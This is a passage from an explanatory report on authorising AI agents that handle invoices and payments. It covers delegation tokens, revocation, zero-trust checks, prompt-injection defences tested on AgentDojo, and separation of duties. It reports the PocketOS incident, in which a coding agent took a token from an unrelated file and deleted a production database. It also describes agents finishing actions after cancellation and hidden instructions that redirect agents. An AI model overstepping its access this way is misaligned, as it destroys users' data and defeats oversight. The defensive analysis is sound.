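2. The agent obtains a token that identifies the agent.
3. The agent sends both to the authorisation server. The clerk's token goes in as the `subject_token` and the agent's as the `actor_token`. The agent also states which system it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
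4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that the agent may act for the clerk. It then decides which permissions to grant.
5. The server issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the accounting system.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The clerk | Identifies the person whose authority the agent uses |
| `act` (actor) | The invoice agent | Identifies who is acting |
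| `aud` (audience) | The accounting system | Restricts where the token works |
| `scope` | Create invoice entries | Restricts what the token permits |
| `exp` (expiry) | Ten minutes from now | Restricts how long the token works |

If the agent leaves out its own token in the third step, delegation is impossible, and the new token names only the clerk. Jones and colleagues give examples of requests with and without delegation, and the two look almost the same. Even when the agent sends both tokens, whether the new one names both the clerk and the agent depends on the server's policy. A company that wants to find agents in its records should therefore inspect the tokens its server issues and check that the accounting system copies the `act` field into its log.

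The standard also does not fully specify how to represent delegation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal, notes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent it across token types or to classify the actor. The `act` field could identify a colleague, an ordinary program or an AI agent, and an investigator may need a separate register to tell which.

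### What the clerk's agent may do

Naming two parties in a token does not settle how much the agent may do. A cautious company gives it only what the person, the agent and the task have in common:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the intersection of sets, which contains only what appears in all of them. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to enter the €18,000 repair invoice.

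| Action | Clerk may do it | Agent may do it | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order for the repairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Create the entry for the repair invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Correct another supplier's entry | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Submit the clerk's travel expenses | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Prepare a payment | No | Yes | No | Refused |

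The rule in the last row prevents the confused deputy problem, because the agent cannot use its own permission to prepare payments for a clerk who lacks that permission. The rule also reduces the risk from the 40 employees who could each have the agent make a payment. A receptionist's request for a payment now fails, and the treasurer can have the agent release only payments that the manager has approved.

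The administrator who writes the agent's instructions is harder to restrict. If the clerk, the manager and the treasurer all delegate their steps to the same agent, a bad instruction could influence all three steps while each request stays within that person's rights. Narrow tasks reduce this danger. An agent asked to "process today's invoices" could add an invented one without exceeding its task, which it could not do if asked to "enter the invoice for order 4471".

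OAuth provides fields for such limits but does not calculate the intersection. In Jones and colleagues' delegation example, the new token has the same scope as the user's token, and the agent's token has no scope. The company has to program the rule into its authorisation server. A token that covers several systems grants all its scopes at every one of them. An agent that requests one token to read orders in one database and write entries in another could end up able to write in both, so it should request a separate token for each.

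### When one agent delegates to another

The invoice agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, for example one that reads scanned attachments. The second agent should receive no more authority than the first had for this task, and usually less:

second agent's permissions = first agent's effective permissions ∩ second agent's own permissions ∩ subtask's permissions

The invoice agent can read the invoice and the order and create an entry. The reading agent needs access only to the invoice. If an instruction hidden in the scan leads it to try to create an entry, the accounting system refuses. The same calculation applies to each further agent, and since an intersection can only remove permissions, authority never grows along the chain.

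OAuth tokens can record such a chain in nested `act` fields, with the current agent outermost and earlier ones further in. But Jones and colleagues state that the earlier agents are "informational only" and that a receiving system must not consider them when deciding on access. The system bases that decision on the current agent and the token's main fields, including the user and the scope.

This leaves a gap if the authorisation server issues tokens with too broad a scope. Suppose a manager and a reporting agent may read salaries, but the manager's invoice agent may not. The invoice agent asks the reporting agent for a cost summary. If the new token has a broad scope, the payroll system checks the manager and the reporting agent, finds that both may read salaries, and releases the figures. The reporting agent then passes them to the invoice agent, which is not allowed to have them. The server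 has to narrow the scope at every exchange, because the payroll system will not do it later.

Even if permissions are perfectly narrowed along the chain, an agent can still misuse rights that the user does have. A manager who may approve invoices up to €25,000 might let an agent approve routine ones. If the agent approves a false invoice for €24,000 because of a fraudulent email, the system accepts the approval because the manager's, agent's and task's permissions all allow it. Enterprise Security Tech relays a similar warning from recent security guidance that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs. Limiting the agent to the permissions shared by the manager, agent and task removes the excess, but the false approval would look just as legitimate.

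### Making an agent stop

When an employee leaves, the company must withdraw everything that rests on that person's authority. When a manager cancels one task, only the authority for that task should end, which is possible only if the company granted it separately. But an agent with its own permissions, like one of BNY's digital employees, keeps them when its manager resigns, so somebody has to take it over or shut it down. According to Microsoft, BNY is developing a formal process for digital employees that will eventually include offboarding.

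Lampson and colleagues revoked delegations by letting them expire. A delegation lasted perhaps 30 minutes unless the recipient asked for a renewal. When a user logged out, the workstation lost the means to renew, so it could act for the user for at most another half hour. This did not work for jobs that had to continue after the user went home. For these, they proposed a separate, always available program that would renew the credentials of jobs the user had chosen, but wrote that they had "not worked out the details".

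Token exchange makes the problem harder, because the new token doesn't depend on the old one. Jones and colleagues note that the protocol doesn't guarantee that revoking the old token also revokes the new one. If the company cancels the clerk's original token at noon, a token the agent obtained with it at 11.55 may still work until it expires.

An agent can also leave behind work that needs no token. If the treasurer resigns while an agent is preparing the day's payments, the agent may already have queued one payment and asked a sub-agent to reserve dollars for another. The queued payment may still go out even after the company sends a cancellation and gets an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process end.

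Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a paper from September 2026, use a similar example to explain why all three signs can mislead:

- An acknowledged cancellation shows that a system accepted or attempted the cancellation. In two common protocols for agents, MCP and A2A, cancelling is a request and does not prove that the underlying work has stopped.
- A revoked token no longer works where systems check it, but other credentials obtained with it, and jobs that a system has already accepted, may continue.
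- The end of a process shows only that one program on one machine has stopped. Sub-agents, timers and queues elsewhere are unaffected.

The method starts with a cut, in which a central ledger retires the authority behind the work, called its root, so that nobody can issue new permissions from it. The method then places a fence at every sink, meaning every system where an action becomes final, such as the bank's payment gateway. Once its fence is in place, the gateway rejects any request that relies on the retired authority, however long ago the agent queued it. Finally, the systems account for actions that got through before their fences were in place. They also account for messages still travelling between them, since two systems can each report an empty queue while a message is in transit.

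The result is one of three verdicts: the old authority can no longer lead to any new action, something is known to be still active, or the evidence is insufficient. If a system never replies, the verdict is insufficient evidence, however long the wait.

Stopping everything connected with the treasurer would also be a mistake. The sub-agent that reserves dollars, for example, may also be working on a request from the finance director. Zhu and Wang let such work continue if the director's authority is sufficient by itself, but the system must explicitly transfer the work to that authority in a single recorded step. Otherwise the shared agent could keep acting on the treasurer's authority without anyone noticing.

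Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to complete the action anyway. The late action succeeded in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. With a cut and a fence, the system rejected it in both cases, as well as in one case after a restart and another where a program was using out-of-date information. All 17 cases ended as expected from the design. A separate checking program reached the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified while keeping the checksums consistent.

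The late action was the same each time, so the comparison is good evidence that the fence caused the difference in outcome. It doesn't measure how often real agents keep acting after they are cancelled. The test ran locally, with harmless records in place of payments and no outside providers, and Zhu and Wang compared their method with token revocation and process exit only by argument, not by experiment. A company would also need its bank and software suppliers to install fences. If a supplier offers no way to block, query or expire old requests, the method can't certify that the work has stopped. It also can't reverse a payment that went through before the fence was in place.

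For now, a company can keep permissions short-lived and ask each supplier what happens to jobs it has already accepted when the company withdraws the authority behind them. The company can also test this before someone resigns by queuing a harmless job and then withdrawing its authority.

### NIST's agent identity project

Much of the technology for these arrangements exists, but there is little agreed guidance on how to combine it for agents. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to develop such guidance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how organisations should identify agents, manage and revoke their keys, and link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. They also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict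 which actions an agent will need to take.

The proposal covers agents inside organisations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. Besides OAuth, NCCoE is considering SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which can create and remove identities across many systems. It is also considering NGAC, the standard for storing permissions as a graph. It plans to produce a practice guide with examples built in its laboratories from commercial products.

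NIST's later blog post *Back to the Future*, which drew on comments on the paper, argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with new software. People commonly give agents their own passwords, which makes it harder to establish who did what. This is a problem particularly in finance and health care, where a person must not be able to later deny making a transaction. Agents that run on an employee's computer under that employee's account cause the same problem, and often have far more access than they need.

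The post also criticises long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use a service. A key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds a copy can use the service, and people often leave copies unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends short-lived tokens that work for one system and a narrow purpose. It also points to DPoP, a method that ties a token to a secret key so a stolen token can't be used without the key. For chains of agents, it mentions work on "transaction tokens", which would help ensure that authority shrinks at each step. The post warns that people who are asked to approve too many requests will approve them without thinking.

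Industry broadly supports this direction. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises responses to a separate NIST request, lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those in favour of unique agent identities, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Several of them sell identity services, so their support is not surprising. The summary also reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a foundation but incomplete for agents.

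The project has moved more slowly than the deployments. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November 2026, reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and still calls the demonstration project "planned". NCCoE has published a summary of the comments. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The page has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", but its description of the agents is otherwise almost the same as in February. Companies that deploy agents today therefore have NIST's questions and general advice, but not yet its worked examples.

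Some commenters on the blog post doubt that better identity will be enough. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies agrees that agents need strong identities but argues that "Identity Is Not Authority". He says that after a system has identified an agent and given it access, the system must still establish that the agent has authority for the particular action, and should refuse to act if it can't. Another commenter writes that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. A third points out that after a company grants an agent authority, the agent may switch tools, delegate or find another route to its goal.

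The objection is sound. The clerk's agent has a token that can prove the agent is genuine, acts for the clerk and may create invoice entries, but not that the company owes €18,000 for repairs or that it hasn't already paid. Booth and colleagues recognise this problem when they ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. More detailed tokens would help, and the blog post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that could limit a token to one payee and one amount. But the system that receives such a token still has to compare it with the action when the agent attempts it, and somebody has to check the invoice against the order before the company grants the token.

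## Checking each action an agent takes

A company can check each action an agent takes by extending zero trust, a security design for people and their devices, to agents. Many older networks checked users when they connected and then let them reach most things inside. A zero-trust system checks every request for access and doesn't grant one just because it comes from inside the company's network.

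### A payment request under zero trust

NIST's SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*, separates making a decision from enforcing it. In the summary by Tetrate, a software vendor, the policy decision point approves or denies each request, and the policy enforcement point carries out the decision. The decision point has two parts, a policy engine that makes the decision and a policy administrator that passes it on. According to ColorTokens' *Zero Trust Architecture*, the enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection between a user and a resource. In practice it is split between the user's computer and a gateway in front of the resource. For payments the gateway matters more, because an agent that controls a computer may be able to bypass the software on it.

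The engine needs evidence for each decision. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide, lists the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, the resource's sensitivity, the user's location and whether their behaviour is consistent.

Suppose the treasurer asks the invoice agent to pay the repair firm its €18,000:

1. The agent sends the request to a gateway in front of the bank connection. The gateway holds the bank's credentials, and the agent does not.
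2. The gateway pauses the request and sends the details to the policy engine, including the agent, the treasurer, the amount and the account.
3. The engine checks the token and the state of the machine the agent runs on. It also looks up the manager's approval and the firm's account on file.
4. The engine compares all this with the company's policy and reaches a verdict.
5. The policy administrator passes the verdict to the gateway, which sends the payment, rejects it or keeps it waiting.

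A yes-or-no system has no good answer when a fact is missing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, add a hold for this case. They write about agents that change engineering designs, but their rule suits payments too. Let *V* be the set of confirmed violations and *U* the set of required facts that are still unknown:

- If *V* contains anything, deny the request.
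- If *V* is empty but *U* is not, hold the request.
- If both are empty, and the action meets any other conditions for its type, allow it.

If the agent names an account that differs from the one on file, the engine denies the payment, even if the order database is offline. If the account matches but the database is offline, the engine can't confirm the order and holds the payment. The hold can end when the database is back online, or a person can review the payment. The engine should not approve it just because an hour has passed without a response, since the order would still be unconfirmed.

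### The evidence an agent's request needs

Most of NIST's evidence concerns who is making a request and from what device. Once a request passes, the system opens a session, which it continues to reassess. But an agent can make hundreds of payments in one session from a healthy machine under a valid identity, and any of them could be wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the remaining gap as the difference between being allowed to call a service and being authorised to make a particular call for a particular task and user. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob $100. Today's systems typically let the agent use the transfer function, which can send any sum to anyone.

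A checker for agents therefore needs more evidence:

| Evidence | Question for the checker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the task call for this action? | A task to pay order 4471 does not cover order 4472 |
| Origin of the data | Where did each value come from? | The account number must come from the supplier file and not from an email |
| Earlier actions | What has the agent already done in this task? | The agent has already paid this invoice once |
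| Amount | How much would leave in total? | Payments above a limit need a manager |
| Rate | How quickly is the agent acting? | More than 20 payments in an hour triggers a hold |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the action? | A draft goes ahead, while a bank transfer needs stronger evidence |

The origin of the values in a tool call matters because an agent may read hidden instructions. An agent can learn from an email that an invoice exists, but the email should not determine which bank account the agent pays. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system that checks where sensitive values in a call come from and whether the call stays within a budget.

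Purpose is harder to check, because somebody has to turn an instruction such as "keep the office in good repair" into limits on what the agent may do. Another system, Task Shield, tests whether an action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a test of relevance, not a separate grant of authority, which seems right. A new coffee machine might make the office more pleasant, but that doesn't entitle the agent to buy one.

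### Ten payments of $900

Suppose the company's American branch requires a manager's approval for any payment above $5,000 and lets the agent make smaller ones alone. A furniture dealer sends a bill for $9,000 and asks to be paid in ten instalments of $900. A checker that looks at one payment at a time allows all ten, because each is below $5,000. The agent, the payee and the purpose are correct each time, but the company has paid $9,000 without the approval that a single payment of that amount would have needed.

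A cumulative check adds up the payments for the same purchase and allows a new one only if

*P* + *R* + *a* ≤ *L*

where *P* is the sum already paid, *R* the sum reserved for payments in progress, *a* the new payment and *L* the limit. After five instalments the total is $4,500. The sixth would raise it to $5,400, so the checker holds it for a manager. By then half the money has gone. If the checker can also see that the order is worth $9,000, it can hold the first instalment.

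For this, the checker needs a record that covers every agent and route by which the branch can pay. Each entry should contain:

- the order, the supplier and the bank account
- the amount and the time
- the agent, and the person it acted for
- the approval, if there was one
- the status of the payment, which may be reserved, paid, cancelled or unknown

Which split purchases the check catches depends on which payments it adds together. A total for each agent misses a purchase split between two agents, and a total for each order misses one split across ten orders. A total for each supplier catches both, but if it never resets, it would also block an honest cleaner's $900 monthly bill in the sixth month. The branch could keep one total per order and another per supplier over 30 days. Someone who invents ten suppliers would still get past both, so the branch might add a total for all payments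 made without approval, though each wider total also holds up more legitimate work.

Even with a complete record, a checker can approve too much spending when requests arrive together. If ten arrive at once and the checker looks up the total before recording any of them, it reads a total of zero each time and allows all ten. To prevent this, it has to check the limit and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Zhou and Zhang note a similar condition for Bounded Agents, a system that tracks session history and budgets. Its guarantee assumes that it admits actions one at a time.

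*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a working guard that keeps part of this record. After each accepted step, it saves the history and the basis for authorising that step. It can then check the next step using only the new request and the saved state, without rereading everything. The prototype keeps this record in memory, though its design allows for permanent storage. A payment checker would need permanent storage, because a restart after the fifth instalment could otherwise reset the total to zero.

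### An authorised request and an authorised outcome

A checker that judges every request correctly can still allow a result the company doesn't want. In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the gap as the difference between what a principal intends to authorise and what an agent ultimately executes. In their example, Alice asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. A planning agent finds an 8 a.m. departure, and a ranking agent picks an economy ticket listed at $235. A booking agent then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees and checks only that the seat is available and the payment goes through. Alice pays $263, although each step looked acceptable to the agent that took it.

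Wu and colleagues trace such gaps to three sources. Instructions are incomplete. Alice's, for example, don't say whether $250 includes fees. Outside content can affect an agent as an instruction would, for example when a banner for business class changes the agent's ranking. And constraints can get lost when several agents share the work, as the budget did here.

They propose five checks during the work. Before planning, the system looks for unstated conditions and raises them with the user. When outside content arrives, it records whether each item is an instruction from the user or just information. It compares each proposed action with the scope of the task. When the agent saves something to memory, the system records where it came from, so that text from a banner can't later be mistaken for Alice's preference. When one agent hands work to another, the system checks the combined result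 against all the constraints. In Alice's case, comparing the final price with the budget would have been enough.

This position paper has no experiments and assumes an honest user and trustworthy checking software. Its check on each action also relies on the agent's interpretation of the scope. If the agent took $250 to mean the listed fare, a booking at $263 would pass. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that every authorisation decision has this weakness, because it includes an unverified estimate of what the user wants. It cites an argument, based on Rice's theorem about the limits of what algorithms can determine about programs, that no general method can verify an agent's behaviour against a requirement about meaning. A system can still check an amount, a merchant and a time window exactly, so it makes sense to put as much of the intention as possible into such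 limits ("$250 including all fees") and treat the rest as a guess.

A correct decision can also become outdated before the agent completes the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies agents that complete an action using an approval or a view of a web page that was valid earlier but no longer authorises it. A success message does not prove that an action worked either. Wang and colleagues describe a design program that reports that a file was saved, even though the dimension that was supposed to change is the same as before.

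### AID-Guard's tests and their cost

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) built a system, described in *AID-Guard*, that follows an approved request until its outcome is known. In their example, a user approves one reimbursement email with a fixed recipient and attachment. A compromised program could swap the attachment just before sending, or the confirmation could get lost after the email goes out, causing the software to send it again.

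AID-Guard checks the exact approved request and the current state of the outside service at the moment of sending. If the outcome is unclear, it keeps the approval reserved. It releases the approval, or allows one replacement, only when there is proof that the original request had no effect and a block that prevents it from arriving late. If the bank's reply about the repair invoice is lost, the €18,000 stays reserved until the bank can show that the first payment will never go through. If the bank offers no such guarantee, the payment stays unresolved until a person sorts it out.

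Tong and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, some with attacks hidden in the material. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash gave these results:

| Protection | Successful attacks, out of 144 runs | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 41 |
| Repeating the user's instructions | 2 | 43 |
| Marking outside text as untrusted (Spotlighting) | 0 | 41 |
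| AID-Guard | 0 | 20 |

On these figures, AID-Guard compares poorly with spotlighting, which stopped as many attacks with no measured loss of performance on ordinary tasks. But there was only one successful attack to prevent, so the test could hardly distinguish the methods. Zero successes in 144 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%.

Another test shows how the extra strictness can help. Tong and colleagues told a Qwen model to carry out 44 attacks, so that safety no longer depended on the model resisting them. AID-Guard contained all 44. Progent, which applies rules to tool calls, contained 30, Spotlighting 15, and CaMeL, which restricts the flow of information, 6. With no protection, 2 attacks failed anyway. Spotlighting relies on the model to heed a warning about outside text, so it naturally does badly once the model is working for the attacker. When the researchers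 submitted the 44 attacks directly, without a model, AID-Guard blocked every one and still let through 44 matching legitimate requests.

Across the two models in the main test, agents failed 38 ordinary tasks with AID-Guard that they had completed without it. In 33 of these, the agent used a permitted function with values that did not match the approved ones. A looser version of AID-Guard accepted values of the right type up to three times. In a new run, this version raised the number of completed tasks from 12 to 22 of 48 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen. None of the 864 attack runs across the versions succeeded. These tests took the list of permitted actions from the benchmark's correct answers. A company would have to write that list itself, and the experiments don't measure how often it would get the list wrong.

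AID-Guard also raised the median time for a successful action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds in an unoptimised prototype, and recovery from a lost reply took about 10 seconds on average. An extra four seconds hardly matters to a supplier who waits a month for payment. Such strict checking is better suited to the step that releases money than to everything the agent does, because losing half of the ordinary tasks would be a serious problem.

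### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for tests, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

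The agent searched for a credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to run one command, which deleted the production volume in nine seconds. Railway required no confirmation. The backups that Crane knew of were in the same volume. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy, while rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the facts, but the model produced it after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command.

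Accounts of the token differ. Crane says that PocketOS created it only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete data. He also says that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest of several levels, and that a suitable level was available, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says that the agent found an AWS key. This is almost certainly wrong, because Crane and Railway both name a Railway token and both published the command, which was sent to Railway.

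Both sides may be partly right about the limits on tokens. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit access to one workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of operation. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, a token for that environment alone might still have allowed its data to be deleted.

| Measure | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Checking identity, device and location | Probably not, because the agent used a valid token from a developer's own machine |
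| Limiting the token to domain changes | Yes |
| Limiting the token to one environment | Only if that environment was not production |
| Comparing each call with the task | Yes, if the checker knew that the task was confined to staging and the agent had no other route to the volume |
| Holding deletions until a person confirms them separately | Yes, unless the person approved by mistake |
| Delaying permanent deletion by 48 hours | No, but PocketOS could have undone it |

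Least privilege is the simplest of these, and it would have worked without anyone predicting what the agent might do. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which rates the controls in such cases for insurers, similarly concludes that PocketOS's lowest rating would improve only if production credentials, deletion commands and backups were out of the agent's reach or needed independent approval, and if the backups were stored elsewhere. Written rules were no substitute for these limits. According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own told the agent not to take destructive steps unasked.

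Railway later recovered the data. It already gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but not programs that used its API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A week after the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the 48 hours now apply to API deletions too. One of Railway's command-line tools for deleting files also won't run for an AI agent, according to its documentation. That wouldn't have helped PocketOS in April, since the agent sent its command straight to the API.

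The case is not unique. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) classifies 199 incidents and attributes 27 to unchecked authority and 25 to actions on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment, recipient or amount. The incidents aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often agents fail. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) proposes that when there is a lasting mismatch between an agent's task and its authority, security teams should record it as a vulnerability, with an owner who must fix or accept it. Under this proposal, PocketOS's token would have counted as a vulnerability from the day someone saved it where the agent could read it.

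### Where the trust goes

Despite its name, a zero-trust company still has to trust people and programs. The gateway that pays the €18,000 relies on a whole group of them, and a fault in any one can produce a bad payment that passes every check.

The people who write the policy are the first to consider, because anyone who raises the approval limit from $5,000 to $50,000 changes every later decision. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes that agents may draft policies but never publish them. This stops an agent from changing the policy directly, though a person may still publish an agent's draft after a quick glance. The paper also warns about the labels a policy uses. If the policy sends "routine" invoices through a lighter check and the agent decides which invoices are routine, the agent can weaken the check without changing the policy.

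The gateway also depends on the identity provider, the service that confirms the identity of users and programs. Anyone who can make that service issue a token in the treasurer's name can make requests that appear to come from the treasurer.

Tool descriptions can also be inaccurate. An agent chooses a tool by its description, and the company may have written its policy from the same text. If a tool described as a currency converter also sends invoices to a stranger, both the agent's choice and the policy are wrong. Zhou and Zhang mention a scheme in which providers sign each version of a description, which helps a company notice an unauthorised change. But a valid signature does not prove that the content is true or complete, as Li and Xia (2026) point out about signed records in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*.

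The enforcement software needs the most trust. Tong and colleagues list what AID-Guard relies on, including the screen on which the user reviews a request, the key that signs the approval, the database of current permissions, a reliable clock and the component that holds the credentials. They say that an attacker who takes over the gateway or the database defeats the protection. AID-Guard also relies on a maintainer's list of every route to the protected systems. The prototype checked all 39 items on its list, but it can't find a route the maintainer left out. The PocketOS token was such a route.

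Some of this trust goes to other companies. On 21 October 2026, Railway disclosed that an intruder may have read customers' stored secrets, which often include database passwords and API keys. Datta (2026) reports in *Railway's security incident*, a post for the database company Prisma, that Railway cancelled API and project tokens created before the breach. A customer that had limited every token after the events of April could still have had to replace its passwords in October.

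Moving trust in this way is still worthwhile, because the company then depends on a few components that it can test, most of which behave the same way each time, rather than on a model's judgement in thousands of decisions. But a mistake in one of these components can affect every payment at once, so the policy author and the administrators of the gateway and the identity service belong on the trust map.

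## Separation of duties when agents prepare and approve work

Companies use separation of duties to ensure that whoever prepares an invoice does not also approve it. A payment gateway can confirm that an invoice has been approved, but the approval provides no protection if it came from the agent that prepared the invoice. Agents can defeat separation of duties in ways that a list of accounts and permissions does not show.

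### Fraud, error and concealment

Dividing the invoice work between people guards against fraud and honest mistakes. It also makes both harder to hide, because anyone who handles both the payments and the records can cover up a theft or an error. So companies usually ask someone who cannot make payments to compare the books with the bank statement.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes a version of this rule, called separation of privilege, among its principles for secure computers. A lock that needs two keys is stronger than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend minimising mechanisms that several users share and depend on, since these can pass information between users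 or fail for all of them. This advice matters for agents because two keys add little security if the same program controls both holders.

Clark and Wilson (1987) applied the rule to business records in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Businesses mainly needed correct books, rather than the secrecy that was the main concern of military systems. Part of their answer was the well-formed transaction, a program that changes data only in ways that keep the books consistent, for example by matching every debit with a credit. But books can balance and still record deliveries that never took place. Separation of duties helps keep the records in line with the outside world. In a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so several people would have to lie to fake a delivery.

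Clark and Wilson's most basic rule is that anyone who may create or certify a program may not also run it on real data. Under this rule, an administrator who writes an invoice agent's instructions should not be able to use the agent to pay anyone. Clark and Wilson accepted that people can collude, and suggested choosing at random who performs a step, so that a dishonest clerk cannot count on a friendly approver.

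### Fixed conflicts and conflicts within one case

Some roles always conflict with each other. For example, a company may bar anyone from being both clerk and treasurer, and it can check this by comparing the lists of people who hold each role.

Other conflicts depend on who did what in a particular case. In a small office, two managers may both enter and approve invoices, provided that neither approves an invoice they entered. The condition for every invoice *i* is

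preparer(*i*) ≠ approver(*i*)

The system needs a reliable history to enforce this, because both managers hold both permissions. NGAC, the permission standard described earlier, can enforce this kind of rule.

Either form can fail with agents if the system compares only account names. Suppose the clerk and the manager each delegate their step to the same agent. The records show two people, and the condition above holds, but one program did both steps.

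### How agents defeat the rule

Separation of duties fails most simply when one agent holds conflicting roles, whether they are assigned to it directly or come from the people it acts for. An agent that inherits an employee's broad permissions can have the same problem, which is discussed later in connection with Amazon's Kiro incident.

An agent's checks of its own work are useful, but the company still needs a second party to approve that work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that work through a computer's command line tried to verify 99.5% of their finished solutions. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the solutions they had correctly identified as wrong.

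Two agents with separate accounts can also share an owner, a memory or an orchestrator (the program that assigns work to agents and passes results between them). An administrator who writes both agents' instructions can make the preparing agent invent an invoice and the checking agent accept it. A shared memory can spread an honest mistake. If the preparing agent saves a false note that a supplier has changed banks, the checking agent may treat it as fact. An orchestrator can also weaken the check by sending the checking agent a summary that leaves out the original order.

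A failure of separation is hardest to see when two agents have different owners and memories but use the same model. If the model tends to read a price before tax as the final price, both agents may make that mistake on the same invoice. A permission list would not reveal the problem because it only shows what each agent can access.

### Twenty errors or 120

Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 invoices and makes an error in 2% of them, or 200. A checker that misses 10% of the errors would let 20 through. If the checker tends to overlook the same errors as the first agent, and so misses 60% of them, it would let 120 through.

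In general, the number of errors that remain is

*N* × *e* × *m*

where *N* is the number of invoices, *e* the share with errors and *m* the share of those errors that the checker accepts. The value of *m* must come from errors that the preparing agent actually makes. A checker might catch 90% of the mistakes in a supplier's demonstration and still miss most of the mistakes in this company's invoices.

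The company may not notice the difference between the checkers in daily use. The worse checker flags 80 invoices and the better one 180, so the worse checker makes the preparing agent look more accurate. To find out which checker it has, the company needs someone to independently check a sample of invoices, including some that the checker passed.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice.

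This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, unlike the 60% in the invoice example. It is still relevant to checking, because a model that would have made the same mistake is likely to accept it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The models are now old, but the result gives an employer little reason to assume that two good models from different companies will make independent errors.

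Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula converts *k* equally correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

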